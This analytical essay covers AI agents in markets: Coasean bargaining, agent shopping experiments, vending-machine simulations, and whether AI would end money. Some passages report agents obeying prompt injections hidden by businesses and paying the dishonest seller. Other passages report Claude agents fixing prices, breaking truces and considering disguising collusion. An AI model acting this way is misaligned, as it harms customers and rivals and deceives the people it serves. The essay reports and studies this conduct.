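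Coase's other famous idea, from 1960, is that when one person's activity harms another, the two sides will settle the matter by agreement if they can bargain at no cost. CORE Econ's *Unit 10 Market successes and failures* gives the example of banana plantations whose pesticide kills fish. Suppose one more field of bananas would earn a plantation $10,000 and cost fishermen $16,000. If the plantation is free to spray, the fishermen can pay it $13,000 to leave the field empty, and both sides gain $3,000. If the fishermen have a right to clean water, the plantation would have to offer them at least $16,000, which is more than the field would earn. The field stays empty in both cases, and the law affects only who ends up richer. But if the plantation is free to spray and a deal would cost more than $6,000 in lawyers and meetings, the plantation grows the bananas.

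### What cheaper transactions could change

Much of the cost of using a market is people's time. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues argue that AI agents could reduce this cost dramatically, since software might learn prices, negotiate, write contracts and check compliance for very little. An agent could compare every phone contract with the calls its user makes, which would hurt companies that profit when customers misjudge their usage. It could also bargain without getting tired, for example by negotiating with dozens of landlords over a summer rental more than a year ahead.

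Agents might also make it practical to use market designs that require too much work from people. One is the deferred acceptance algorithm, which the mathematicians David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published in 1962. Suppose 1,000 nurses want jobs at 200 hospitals. Each nurse applies to her first choice. Each hospital provisionally keeps the best applicants it has room for and rejects the others, who apply to their next choices. A hospital can drop a nurse it was keeping if a better one applies. When no rejected nurse has anywhere left to apply, the matches become final. No nurse and hospital would then both prefer each other to the matches they got, and no nurse could have done better by lying about her preferences. But each nurse may have to rank 200 hospitals, and each hospital 1,000 nurses. Shahidi and colleagues think agents could work out such rankings from a description in ordinary language.

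AI agents won't necessarily lower prices. Many economists expected the internet to make sellers charge the same price for the same product, but this largely didn't happen. Agents could even help sellers charge more by finding each customer the product that suits her best and that she would be least willing to give up.

Who supplies the agent also matters. Shahidi and colleagues distinguish an agent that a shopper brings herself from a "bowling-shoe" agent, which a platform lends her as a bowling alley lends shoes. A platform's agent may have better information about the shop, but it can steer her towards whatever earns the platform most. Rothschild, in *Economists can help ensure the AI disruption brings society to the good*, expects shoppers to bring their own agents eventually. He warns that platforms could prevent this by refusing to let outside agents communicate with sellers. Platforms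 that did so would be deliberately keeping transaction costs high, however good the agents became.

Shahidi and colleagues set superintelligence aside in a footnote. In slides for a talk with the same title, Horton, Shahidi and colleagues (2025) also assume that people will still have wants and will use markets to satisfy some of them. They address how well markets could work if people go on using them, but give no reason to think that people would still have anything to sell.

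### Bargaining over noise

In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Krier applies similar reasoning to conflicts that people now leave to governments. He works on AI policy at Google DeepMind but wrote the essay in a personal capacity. He imagines that everyone has an agent that knows their preferences in detail, for example that they can put up with loud music on a Saturday but not on a Sunday.

Suppose a town bans loud music after 11 p.m. unless all the neighbours agree, and a student would pay up to $200 to hold a party until 2 a.m. Nine of her ten neighbours would accept $10 each. The tenth has a newborn baby and would want $60. The total is $150, less than she would pay, so everyone could gain from a deal. Today she would have to negotiate with each neighbour herself, and she probably wouldn't bother. AI agents could settle the matter in seconds. If the baby were ill that night and its father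 wanted $150, the total would be $240, so the agents would find no deal and the music would stop at 11.

Because any neighbour can block the party, each has a reason to exaggerate. If all ten ask for $10 more than they really want, the total rises to $250 and the deal fails. Krier proposes a bargaining club in which each member privately enters the lowest payment they would accept, and software turns the figures into a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. He thinks members would have no reason to inflate their figures, because everyone would receive the same price and an inflated figure could only make the deal fail.

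A common price can also block good deals. The father won't accept less than $60, so the student would have to pay all ten neighbours $60 each, $600 in total. If she pays each neighbour the minimum they state, they have a reason to exaggerate again. In 1983 the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that even one buyer and one seller can face this problem. If neither knows how much the other values a thing, and either might value it more, no voluntary bargaining rule can guarantee every worthwhile trade without an outside subsidy. Faster agents would not change this, because the obstacle is private information. An agent that could prove how much noise bothered its user might overcome this obstacle, but many people would not want to reveal so much.

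Krier also suggests charging people a percentage of the price they claim. A homeowner who blocked a development by valuing her house at $10 million would owe $100,000 a year at 1 percent. This would discourage bluffing but also punish someone who honestly did not want to sell at any ordinary price.

Unequal wealth is a more basic difficulty. Suppose a cleaner would want $60 to give up a quiet night but could afford to pay only $10 for one, and her neighbour values a party at $40. If she starts with a right to quiet, he won't pay enough to hold the party, but if he starts with a right to make noise, she can't pay enough to stop it. The starting rights therefore determine whether the party happens as well as who gets paid, even though bargaining is free. Krier accepts this and would leave the choice of starting rights to democratic politics. He would also give everyone an equal vote on some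 matters, such as the character of a neighbourhood, and have governments or charities pay for basic agents for the poor. These limits are sensible, but they leave the hardest decisions to the political system he considers slow and dysfunctional.

People can also make bargaining difficult on purpose. Barry, Hatfield and Kominers show in *Coasean Keep-away* that what they call voluntary transaction costs can be high even when there are few parties and nothing prevents them from talking. For instance, a nightclub that expects to lose from a negotiation could make its manager hard to reach, and its AI agent could stall just as effectively. Easier bargaining would also make extortion easier. If the law let people make noise until someone paid them to stop, one person's agent could threaten a thousand households and ask each for a dollar.

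Krier does not expect agents to replace the state. Courts would still have to enforce the deals, and governments would have to forbid dangers that nobody can price, such as engineered pandemics. He also discusses what Acemoglu calls the political Coase theorem. In return for people's support, a ruler may promise not to take their property, but no court can enforce the promise. Krier hopes that public records and automated audits would make cheating more embarrassing. They might restrain a government that needs votes, but they might not restrain a superintelligence stronger than the courts.

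### When everyone can make an offer

Low transaction costs can make a market worse by filling it with offers. Suppose a better job is worth an extra $10,000 to an applicant. If an application takes $50 worth of her time, she will apply only if she thinks she has at least a 1 in 200 chance. If her agent can apply for one cent, a 1 in a million chance is enough. Other applicants' agents will apply on the same basis, and the employer will have to sort through thousands of hopeless applications. Shahidi and colleagues cite evidence that AI has already begun to flood employers with applications. A reader commenting on Krier's essay pointed out that the effort of applying used to show an employer who really wanted the job.

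Employers could use AI to read the applications, though applicants could then use better AI to write ones that it rates highly. Employers could also charge a fee. If it were $5, the worker in the example would need a 1 in 2,000 chance of success for an application to be worthwhile. The internet company Cloudflare already lets website owners charge AI agents that visit their pages, and Shahidi and colleagues expect social networks to consider charging for posts. Such fees would deliberately restore some of the deterrent that agents had removed. A fee is less wasteful than an hour of form-filling, because someone receives the money, but it would deter poor applicants more than rich ones.

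### Experiments with agents that trade

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) tested how well AI agents shop in a simulated market. Each customer's agent had to find a restaurant or building contractor that offered everything the customer wanted at the lowest price. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses, all invented. An order that met every requirement was worth twice its average price to the customer, and any other order was worth nothing. If a meal usually cost $20 and the agent found it for $18, the customer gained $22. If the restaurant lacked the parking she had asked for, she lost the $18.

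With an ordinary search tool, the leading models did better than a rule that always chose the cheapest business with the right menu. When Bansal and colleagues gave the agents the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result. But when a search returned 100 businesses instead of three, customers' total gains fell by 4.3 percent with GPT-4o, by 44 percent with GPT-5 set to minimal reasoning, and by 65.4 percent with Claude Sonnet 4.

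The agents were also too quick to agree, so restaurants in such a market would gain more from replying quickly than from improving their food. The agents chose the first offer they received 60 to 100 percent of the time. Bansal and colleagues estimate that replying first gave a business a 10- to 30-fold advantage, although in GPT-4.1's best case it was only 4.5-fold (it chose the first offer 60 percent of the time and the third 13.3 percent).

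Some businesses in the experiment also tried to deceive the agents with fake awards, invented reviews or false warnings about rivals. Others used prompt injection, hiding text that looks like an instruction to the AI. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of this, but the hidden instructions often led GPT-4o to send every payment to the dishonest business. Rothschild argues that researchers should compare agents with the people they would replace rather than with perfect shoppers. People also fall for fake reviews and settle for the first acceptable offer, and the Microsoft experiment did not measure how often they do.

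A reader of Krier's essay raised a different worry at Cosmos Institute, that bargaining over everything would favour whoever had the better agent. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested this with real people and their belongings. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 Anthropic employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and each got $100 to spend. Their agents then traded for a week without consulting them. One agent bought its owner the same kind of snowboard he already had. In total, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

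Anthropic ran the market four times with the same people and goods. In two runs, everyone had Claude Opus 4.5, then its strongest model. In the other two, each person had an equal chance of getting Opus or Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model. For the same item, an Opus agent got $2.68 more than a Haiku agent when selling and paid $2.45 less when buying. Someone who bought ten things and sold ten through Haiku would therefore have ended up about $51 worse off than through Opus, in a market where the average price was about $20. One broken bicycle sold for $65 through Opus and $38 through Haiku. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no clear difference.

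People did not seem to notice when they had the weaker agent. On a scale where 4 meant that a deal was fair to both sides, they rated Opus's deals 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's. A split at least that uneven would occur about a third of the time if each person chose at random. The participants were colleagues trading small items in one office, so the experiment can't show how large the gap between the agents would be in negotiations over a house or a salary. But a person who can't tell that her agent is getting her worse deals has no reason to replace it, which weakens Krier's argument that competition will eliminate bad agents.

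### Cartels among vending machines

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, has studied longer-lasting businesses. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the company's main test, in which an agent runs a simulated vending-machine business for a year, ordering stock, setting prices and dealing with suppliers, some of them dishonest. The agent starts with $500 and is scored on the money it has at the end. In the Arena version, several agents run machines at the same location and can email, trade with and pay one another.

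Futurism reports that Claude Opus 4.6 formed a cartel with its rivals to fix prices and steered them towards expensive suppliers. Its successors did not behave consistently better or worse. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that Opus 4.8 colluded less than earlier models but earned less. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5 was the only model to propose price-fixing in five Arena runs against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Opus 4.8 accepted these proposals, and GPT-5.5 never did. Fable 5, which finished last, described price-fixing as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later in the same run considered passing it off as "market stabilization".

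Andon Labs then ran 24 more simulations of other businesses. Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of its 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of its 12. If the two models were equally likely to form cartels, a gap that large would occur by chance about one time in ten, so the result suggests but does not establish that Fable 5 is more likely to form them.

In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol won an Arena round with about $7,400, ahead of Claude Opus 5 (about $7,000) and Kimi K3 (about $3,200), according to TechFeed. The agents knew that their rivals were AIs but not which models. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*, Opus 5 recognised that price-fixing might break American antitrust law but later proposed minimum prices. It also broke 11 truces, compared with two for GPT and one for Kimi.

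The set-up may have encouraged this behaviour. The instructions for an Arena test of another model, Claude Mythos Preview, included a threat to shut down the less profitable agents, according to the reference page *Andon Labs*. Fable 5 also reasoned at one point that it could skip a payment because the customers were only part of the simulation. A model might behave better if it believed that real people would lose money, or it might hide its conduct more carefully.

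These experiments cannot directly show how a superintelligence would trade, but some of their results are more likely than others to hold for stronger agents. Newer models will probably be less confused by long lists, less hasty in accepting offers and less gullible, because these are failures of ability. Sonnet 4.5 already resisted tricks that fooled GPT-4o. The advantage of having a better agent is more likely to persist, because it depends on the gap between the two sides' agents. That gap would stay the same if everyone's agent improved equally, and grow if only some people could afford the best.

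Whether AI agents form cartels depends on their goals and on who might punish them, as well as on their ability. A more capable agent may be better at finding partners and hiding the deal. But among Claude models, the tendency to collude fell in Opus 4.8 and rose again in Fable 5, which suggests that training matters at least as much as ability. A developer could probably train an agent to refuse such deals, but a business might not want to buy that agent if its rivals used ones that would collude.

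### How far to separate agent markets from people

One way to limit the damage is to keep agents' markets partly separate from everyone else's. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) introduces the term "sandbox economy" for linked digital markets where AI agents trade with one another. The permeability of a sandbox economy is how much events inside it can affect the outside economy, and vice versa. Microsoft's experiment was almost impermeable, since nobody received a meal or paid for one. Three of Anthropic's four runs were also sealed off, but in the fourth, people handed over the goods their agents had sold.

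Suppose a research laboratory gives 1,000 agents credits to bid for computing time. If the credits buy nothing else, a crash in their value wastes some computing time and does little other harm. But if the agents can exchange credits for dollars and borrow against them, a crash could cause losses for a bank and then its depositors. Designers have to set limits in advance, because agents can make thousands of decisions before a person notices a problem.

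Stock exchanges already use limits of this kind. On 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by several percent within minutes as automated traders sold to one another. Reacting faster than any human regulator could have, one exchange's software applied a built-in rule that paused trading in an important futures contract for five seconds. Prices soon began to recover.

Completely separating the agent economy from the human one would defeat the purpose, since people want agents to get them real houses, jobs and bicycles. Partial separation is hard to maintain. Players of online games have long sold virtual gold for real money despite rules against it, and businesses with valuable credits would be tempted to do the same. The company that controlled exchange between the two economies could also charge for access, much like the closed platforms that worry Rothschild. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield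 and Koh, 2025) treats how people and agents deal with each other as a design choice. That is true as long as people can enforce their choice, but a superintelligence that wanted to trade outside its sandbox might persuade or pay someone to let it.

### Firms staffed by copies

Much of a manager's work arises because employees know different things and do not always want what the owner wants. An AI firm might avoid many of these problems. Dwarkesh Patel argues, in an essay quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The wisdom of Dwarkesh* (2025), that most people underestimate the advantages AIs would have from being digital. A company with one excellent AI negotiator could run a thousand copies of it the same day. *Beyond the Sum* (2025) adds that a firm could start or stop agents as demand changed, and agents could share everything they learned.

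In the earlier formula, copies of an AI agent would greatly reduce m, the cost of managing work inside the firm. Agents would also reduce t, the cost of using the market, but a firm's agent would still have to check whether an outside supplier's agent was lying. Copies that kept the same goals could skip such checks, so AI might favour very large firms.

Even a single huge firm could have something like a market inside it. *Alignment as Institutional Design* applies Coase's question about why firms exist to the parts of one AI system. If every part competed with every other for resources, the competition would use more computation than the work itself. Grouping the parts into modules that cooperate internally and compete with other modules would use less. An automated firm might organise its departments in the same way. But if the AI copies in each department were told to maximise their own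 budget, they might mislead other departments, much as human departments do.

A firm whose managers and staff were all copies of an AI would have no wages, recruitment or careers. It would still need to own machines, rent computing power, sign contracts and take legal responsibility for damage, so it would still exist as a legal person with assets, debts and shareholders, but not as a group of people who work together. A company is also a convenient way to give many copies a single bank account, as the discussion of AI owners showed.

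*Looking back from 2041*, an imagined history, suggests one order in which AI might replace people in companies. The first companies without human workers appear in 2032. They have human boards and are mostly gimmicks. Automated management then spreads quickly, while people keep doing the tasks that suit them until cheap general-purpose robots arrive in the late 2030s. The story isn't evidence of when these changes will happen, and some may come sooner. *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2026) describes how Andon Labs has already extended its experiment to real cafés, stores and radio stations.

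In that history, the directors are among the last people to remain, but their legal power might mean little in practice. A board that meets four times a year cannot review the decisions of a company that makes thousands of them an hour, so it would have to rely on summaries that the company's own AI wrote. The directors could use a different AI to check those summaries, if they could find one that was capable enough and had no reason to cooperate with the first.

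Rival firms might also run copies of the same model. Suppose two firms' vending machines split 100 customers evenly and each drink costs $1 to supply. At a price of $3, each machine makes $2 × 50 = $100. If one cuts its price to $2.90 and wins every customer, it makes $1.90 × 100 = $190, so each firm has a reason to undercut the other. But two copies with the same instructions and information might each predict that the other will make the same choice. If both cut the price, each machine makes only $1.90 × 50 = $95. Each copy would then keep its price at $3 without communicating with the other, and antitrust investigators would find no agreement between them.

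Copies of the same model don't always act as one, however. In Anthropic's all-Opus markets, agents haggled with each other over prices because they represented different people. Copies may compete quite hard when they serve different owners, see different data and cannot be sure what the others will do.

Counting companies would not reveal which of these was happening. American regulators often measure concentration by squaring each firm's percentage share of the market and adding the results. Ten equal firms score 10 × 10² = 1,000, well below the threshold of 1,800 for a highly concentrated market in the 2023 guidelines. If all ten ran copies of the same model, and the copies set prices as a single firm would, a score of 100² = 10,000 would describe the market better. Regulators could require rivals to use models from different developers, which might bring more variety to what they sell.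 But this would not guarantee competition on price, since the agents that made and broke truces in the July Arena round came from three different companies.

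## What money does, and whether abundance would end it

The AI agents in those experiments all traded in dollars, real or simulated. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX and Tesla, thinks people will have no reason to care about dollars by 2036. Whether he is right depends on what money does. It is a means of exchange when a shopper hands it over for bread, a unit of account when a landlord writes a rent of $1,500 into a lease, and a store of value when a worker saves some for next year. One currency doesn't have to serve all three purposes. After decades of high inflation, many Argentines pay for groceries in pesos but price flats and keep their savings in dollars. AI could likewise end one use of money without ending the others.

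### Why people use money at all

Suppose a baker wants shoes, a shoemaker wants fish and a fisher wants bread. No two of them can barter, because in each pair only one wants what the other makes. With a single coin, they can all trade. The baker buys shoes with it, the shoemaker spends it on fish, and the fisher spends it on bread. If making each product costs 1 in effort and each buyer values the purchase at 3, all three gain 2, and the coin is back with the baker.

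They could also have managed without the coin if they had kept track of who had supplied whom. In *Money Is Memory* (1998), the economist Narayana Kocherlakota compared an economy that uses money with one in which people know the full history of everyone they have dealt with, directly or through others. He proved that such a memory lets people reach any outcome they could reach with money. Whenever a coin would have changed hands, they can take one unit off the buyer's imaginary balance and add it to the seller's, and then refuse to supply anyone whose balance is empty. Money can't always achieve what memory can, because a memory can hold more information than a coin. For example, neighbours might feed a penniless baker if they knew that a flood had ruined her flour.

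On the Pacific island of Yap, people used large stone discs as money and often left them in place when ownership changed. The anthropologist William Henry Furness reported in 1910 that one family's wealth was a stone that had sunk at sea generations earlier, and that everyone still agreed the family owned it.

A rival theory, which the German economist Georg Friedrich Knapp set out in 1905, holds that the state creates money. A government demands taxes in its own currency, so taxpayers have to get hold of some. British colonial governments in Africa, for instance, imposed cash taxes on huts, so villagers who had little use for shillings had to sell crops or work for wages to get them. Taxes can create demand for a currency, but people may keep using it after the taxes stop. When Somalia's government collapsed in 1991, people went on using its shilling notes even though no central bank backed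 them and no national tax office collected them.

### The claim that AI will end money

Elon Musk said on a podcast in July 2026 that money won't matter in 2036 (Ramesh, 2026, *"Money won't matter in 2036" Elon Musk predicts*). He reasoned that people mainly want money for things like food, housing, transport and entertainment. If machines supply more of these than people can use, he sees no point in holding money. He did not name anything that would replace it. He also warned that AI may be in charge by 2036, in which case human money could stop mattering however much the machines produced.

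OpenAI has been more cautious, warning only that investors' returns might be worthless after AGI. It told investors in its for-profit arm that "it may be difficult to know what role money will play" by then, and that it would be wise to think of their investment as a kind of donation.

Musk's argument assumes that AI will make goods nearly free and that people need money only to ration scarce goods. If both are true, his conclusion follows. Nobody pays for ordinary air, for example, because it isn't scarce.

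Whether something is "nearly free" depends on its price relative to income, because central banks influence prices in dollars. Suppose AI makes the economy ten times as productive. If total spending in dollars stayed the same, prices would fall by about 90 percent. But a central bank that wanted 2 percent inflation would try to create enough money to prevent this. A loaf of bread might still cost $3 while the average income rose tenfold. Bread would be equally affordable in both cases, and people would still pay for it with money.

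### What abundance would leave scarce

The Daily Economy's *No, AI Won't Make Money Obsolete* argues that abundance shifts scarcity to other things rather than ending it. Cheap construction would not create more land in central Tokyo, for example, so people would still need some way to decide who lives there.

The clearest cases are positional goods, which are valuable because others have less of them or none. Suppose a town of 1,000 households has 100 houses with a view of the lake, and everyone's income rises a hundredfold. Furniture and food become trivial expenses, but there are still only 100 views. If the keenest families keep offering the same share of their income for one, the price also rises a hundredfold. The town could hand out the houses by lottery instead. A winner who didn't care about the lake would then want to swap with a loser who did, and if many people made such swaps,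 something would probably come to serve as money. AI could give everyone a convincing virtual lake, which might satisfy people who like water, but it could not give everyone the best house in town.

Land can be scarce without being positional. Much of the price of a city flat reflects a short journey to work, and people without jobs would have less reason to pay for that. AI could therefore make some expensive land cheap even if the amount of land stayed the same.

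The Daily Economy also lists the time of surgeons, trial lawyers and performers. Patients may be glad to have a machine operate, but people may well still prefer human performers, as Ben Thompson expects.

Energy could become far cheaper and still run short. Humanity uses energy at a rate of about 20 terawatts, and the Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight. If energy use grew by 30 percent a year, it would exceed the amount the Earth absorbs in about 33 years. Machines could collect more energy in space, but until they did, somebody would have to decide how to use the limited supply.

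Computing power is already scarce, and progress in AI has increased demand for it. SpaceX leases about 325,000 AI chips to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month, and a repricing in October 2026 raised the rent by about 60 percent, according to the Chinese commentary *SALP Letter 5与冯骥长文同周发布* (虎嗅网, 2026). Better AI makes each chip more useful, so companies may bid more for chips even as the services those chips provide get cheaper.

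If AI advances as far as Musk expects, his first premise is therefore likely to hold for food and furniture, but not for everything people want. Spending would shift towards whatever stayed scarce, so a few goods might take up most of people's budgets.

### What money does besides rationing

Money also lets people put off deciding what to buy. A woman with $10,000 in the bank doesn't need to know whether she will want a dentist or a lawyer next year. The Daily Economy considers uncertainty perhaps the decisive argument for money, because new technology brings new risks that people need insurance and credit to deal with. A company that borrows to build a power station has to promise the lender something definite in ten years. It could promise electricity or copper, but a lender who might want neither would prefer money she can spend on anything.

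Existing debts would also keep money in use for a long time. Someone with a $300,000 mortgage would still owe $300,000 if bread were free. Abundance would make money matter more to her if it lowered wages along with prices. If both fell by 90 percent and her pay dropped from $60,000 to $6,000, she would owe fifty years' pay instead of five.

Prices also carry information about what is scarce, as Hayek argued, and can show how urgently people want something. After a storm, a hospital would offer more for the first repair robot than a golf club would. But a single AI that ran the whole economy could decide who gets the robot by using shadow prices, which nobody earns or pays. Even in poor families, parents and children don't usually charge one another for dinner, because they share a household budget. The need for money seems to depend less on how much machines produce than on how many separate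 owners deal with one another. Musk's second premise therefore fails in an economy with many owners, though money might disappear in an economy run by one AI even if goods were still scarce.

### What perfect records would change

Kocherlakota's theorem suggests another way AI could end money. If people need money because they lack a shared record of past exchanges, AI systems that tracked every favour and delivery could make money unnecessary.

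Better records would first replace tokens, meaning the notes, coins and digital equivalents that people pass from hand to hand. Bank ledgers have already done much of this. A $40 balance is a very short record of roughly how much more its owner has supplied than taken, but it is still money because she can spend it.

To do without balances as well, people would have to let the AI judge each request from the person's whole history. It might give a nurse a holiday because she had worked hard, and bread to a newcomer because he had lost everything. People would then have to agree whether a week spent caring for a parent counts for more than fifty loaves. Balances avoid most of these arguments, because two strangers can use them without agreeing on what people deserve. But balances are unfair to the carer, who gets no credit.

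Records also work only if a bad one has consequences. Suppose the baker, shoemaker and fisher trade every week without a coin. Each gains 3 − 1 = 2 a week by taking part. If the baker takes her shoes but refuses to bake, she gets 3 this week, and then nothing because the others shut her out. With a weekly discount factor δ, she does better to bake if

2 + 2δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 3

This simplifies to δ ≥ 1/3, so any reasonably patient baker will cooperate. But if she could return each week under a new name, she would get 3 every week without baking, at least until the others stopped trusting strangers. AI agents could do this easily, because an agent with a bad record could start a copy with a clean one. A seller who takes a coin needs to check only that the coin is genuine, not who is paying. Tokens might therefore be more useful among AI agents than among people, unless each agent had a registered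 identity it could not discard.

Perfect records would also give power to whoever kept them, since the keeper of a universal ledger could cut off anyone's food by changing one entry.

### Whose acceptance would count

The payment systems companies have built for AI agents mostly move money that people already use. Visa and Mastercard let a customer give her agent a stand-in card number with limits on how the agent may use it. With Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, she signs a digital instruction, for example to buy certain shoes if they fall below $80. The shop can then prove that she authorised the purchase.

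In 2025 the cryptocurrency company Coinbase launched x402, a payment system suited to machines buying from other machines. When an agent asks a website for data, the site replies with a price and the web's standard code for "payment required". The agent pays in stablecoins, digital tokens that the issuer promises to redeem for a fixed sum, usually one dollar each, and the site releases the data. Card companies often charge a fixed fee of around 30 cents, which rules out one-cent payments, while a stablecoin transfer can cost a fraction of a cent. Even with this new payment method, the unit of account is still usually the dollar.

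AI models might choose differently if given a free choice. In early 2026 the Bitcoin Policy Institute, which promotes Bitcoin, asked 36 models which money they would use in various situations. They most often picked Bitcoin for long-term savings and stablecoins for everyday payments, and a few suggested units of energy or computing. These answers are weak evidence because the models had no real expenses and learned about money from human writing, much of it by Bitcoin's admirers.

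Searle held that collective acceptance makes something money. If he was right, and machines made 99 of every 100 payments, their choices could matter more than ours. An agent that works for a person has little reason to collect a token that its owner can't spend, so the owner's acceptance still counts. But the agent could use a different currency with other agents and convert it whenever its owner needed dollars.

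Suppose a dollar payment costs an agent 3 cents and a payment in a new token costs 0.1 cents. If the two agents in a deal use different moneys, each pays another 5 cents to convert. When a share s of all agents use the token, the average cost of a payment is 0.1 + 5(1 − s) cents for an agent that uses it, and 3 + 5s cents for one that uses dollars. The token is cheaper if

0.1 + 5(1 − s) < 3 + 5s

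or s > 0.21. At the start, when s is 0, no single agent gains by switching, because it would pay 5.1 cents instead of 3. But a company whose model ran a quarter of all agents could switch them together, and every other agent would then have a reason to follow. People had no vote in this example, and neither did the central bank.

Taxes would work against such a change. As long as an agent's owner owes tax in dollars, she needs the agent to earn dollars. That need would weaken if AI systems owned themselves, paid no tax and bought mainly electricity and computing from one another. People who wanted something from these systems would then have to earn the systems' money, much as African villagers once had to earn shillings.

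### Energy or computing time as money

The idea of money based on energy dates back at least to the 1930s, when an American movement called Technocracy proposed replacing dollars with energy certificates. Each citizen would receive an equal allotment, and unused certificates would expire, so nobody could save or lend them. The certificates would have served as a unit of account but not as a lasting store of value. In 2024 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested a related idea he called "universal basic compute", in which everyone would get a share of an AI system's computing power that they could use, sell or give away.

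In a November 2026 letter to his investors, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the hedge fund Situational Awareness, compared businesses by their revenue per kilowatt-hour. 虎嗅网 reports his figures as $0.15 for Bitcoin mining, $1.30 for OpenAI, $2.70 for Anthropic, and $11 for AI services sold to outside customers. These figures measure the value of electricity in dollars, and the best use earns more than seventy times as much as the worst. They are evidence against 虎嗅网's description of electricity turned into computing as a "hard currency" for comparing businesses. A kilowatt-hour is a fixed amount of energy, but its value depends on what someone can do with it and on when and where they get it.

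Computing time has another problem as a unit for loans. Aschenbrenner estimates that better algorithms have roughly tripled what a given amount of computing can achieve each year, according to 凤凰网's *“AI股神”167页投资信引爆硅谷，马斯克亲自下场点评* (2026). At that rate, someone who borrowed 1,000 hours on a certain chip and repaid 1,000 hours two years later would give back enough for nine times as much work. Defining the unit as a fixed number of calculations would shift the risk to the lender. If the cost of a calculation halved every year, a lender repaid after two years would get back a quarter of the value she had lent.

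An AI that spent nearly all its income on computing time might want to be paid in it, just as a firm with costs in euros likes to have sales in euros. But unused computing time can't be stored, so to save it the AI would have to hold a data centre operator's promise of future time, and the value of that promise would depend on the operator's ability to deliver.

### Whether savings would still be worth having

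Money saved now could end up buying little that matters even if money still exists. Suppose a woman earns $50,000 a year and has saved $10,000, enough to raise one year's spending by 20 percent. Suppose also that by 2036 everyone receives goods worth $5 million a year at today's prices. If she kept her savings in cash that held its buying power, they would add only 0.2 percent to what she receives that year. If her benefit depends on the percentage increase, waiting would have cut the value of her savings to her by about 99 percent, even though shops still took dollars.

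If she had bought something that grew a hundredfold, it would still add 20 percent. Saving can therefore still be worthwhile, but only if her savings grow about as fast as everything else, and she keeps her claim to them and lives long enough to enjoy them. Savings would also be most useful if abundance arrived late. Someone who lost her job in 2028 and received her first generous state payment in 2034 would need to cover six years of rent.

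Some wants also grow with wealth. A person who owns one island may gain little from another, but someone who wants to cure every disease or live for a thousand years could always use more money. Aschenbrenner has said that he is saving to buy entire galaxies, according to Landymore (2026), in *Least Delusional AI Investor Said He's Saving Money to Buy Entire Galaxies*.

### Aschenbrenner's letter on gold, land and bonds

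Aschenbrenner's letter, dated 24 November, predicts "full-on superintelligence" in 2028. Dina (2026), in *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees ‘full-on superintelligence in 2028’*, reports that he expects most of today's companies to lose their value along the way. Aschenbrenner estimates that AI will create more than $500 trillion of wealth and destroy about the same amount, which is roughly all the private wealth in the world today.

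Much of a company's market value today reflects advantages that its accounts don't record, such as skilled staff and products that rivals can't easily copy. 虎嗅网 reports that the letter divides the roughly $77 trillion value of American non-financial companies into $28 trillion for physical assets, $5 trillion for intellectual property on the books and $44 trillion for everything else. Large American companies trade at about 5.5 times the book value of their assets, compared with one to two times for most of the period from the 1930s to the 1980s. If that ratio fell to 1.5 and the assets stayed the same, shares would lose about 73 percent of their value.

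He also doesn't think people could protect their wealth by moving it into traditional safe assets. Landymore (2026), in *Former OpenAI Researcher Says Superintelligent AI Is About to Make Gold Worthless*, quotes him on an investor who moves from ruined bonds into gold. If AI makes it possible to mine asteroids in the early 2030s, he writes, "gold will become ample, and prices will collapse." Property would also lose value because robots could build cheaply anywhere, so a plot near other buildings would lose its advantage.

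The argument about gold has a precedent. Spain imported huge quantities of silver from its American colonies in the sixteenth century, and Spanish prices roughly quadrupled over the century, so each silver coin bought far less. But doubling the world's gold would mean bringing back a little over 200,000 tonnes, as much as people have ever mined. NASA's OSIRIS-REx mission, which returned from an asteroid in 2023, brought back about 120 grams of rock and dust, less than a billionth of that weight. A superintelligence with self-building factories in space might eventually manage this, but if it arrived when Aschenbrenner expects, it would have only a few years to do so by the early 2030s. Still, the price could fall before any gold arrived, as soon as people believed the mines were coming, because they hold gold largely on the expectation that it will stay scarce.

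His argument about property is stronger for buildings than for land. Robots could copy any house and build pleasant new towns in places where nobody wants to live today. But they could not build more houses overlooking Central Park without making the view worse. The owner of an ordinary suburban house might lose a lot and have no shares in AI companies to make up for it.

Bridgewater, an investment firm, has recommended almost the opposite. It argues that gold and real estate help investors diversify against the weaknesses of purely financial assets. It worries that governments and companies will compete for critical goods, as in a war, and that claims on future cash will then buy less than their owners expected.

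Critics have questioned the letter's timetable too. 虎嗅网 objects that Aschenbrenner extends straight lines on graphs into the future, relies largely on AI companies' own figures and underestimates how long it takes to build power lines and turbines. It also expects white-collar workers to use their votes if they lose their jobs. 凤凰网 notes that Aschenbrenner admits one important curve, for how quickly Claude will automate Anthropic's research, is an assumption and not a fit to data. Musk replied that Aschenbrenner was right about superintelligence and robots but that timing matters a great deal to an investor. The Economist's *Leopold Aschenbrenner’s letter is wacky—and important* (2026) presents the letter as a sign of how far the views of Silicon Valley and Wall Street have diverged.

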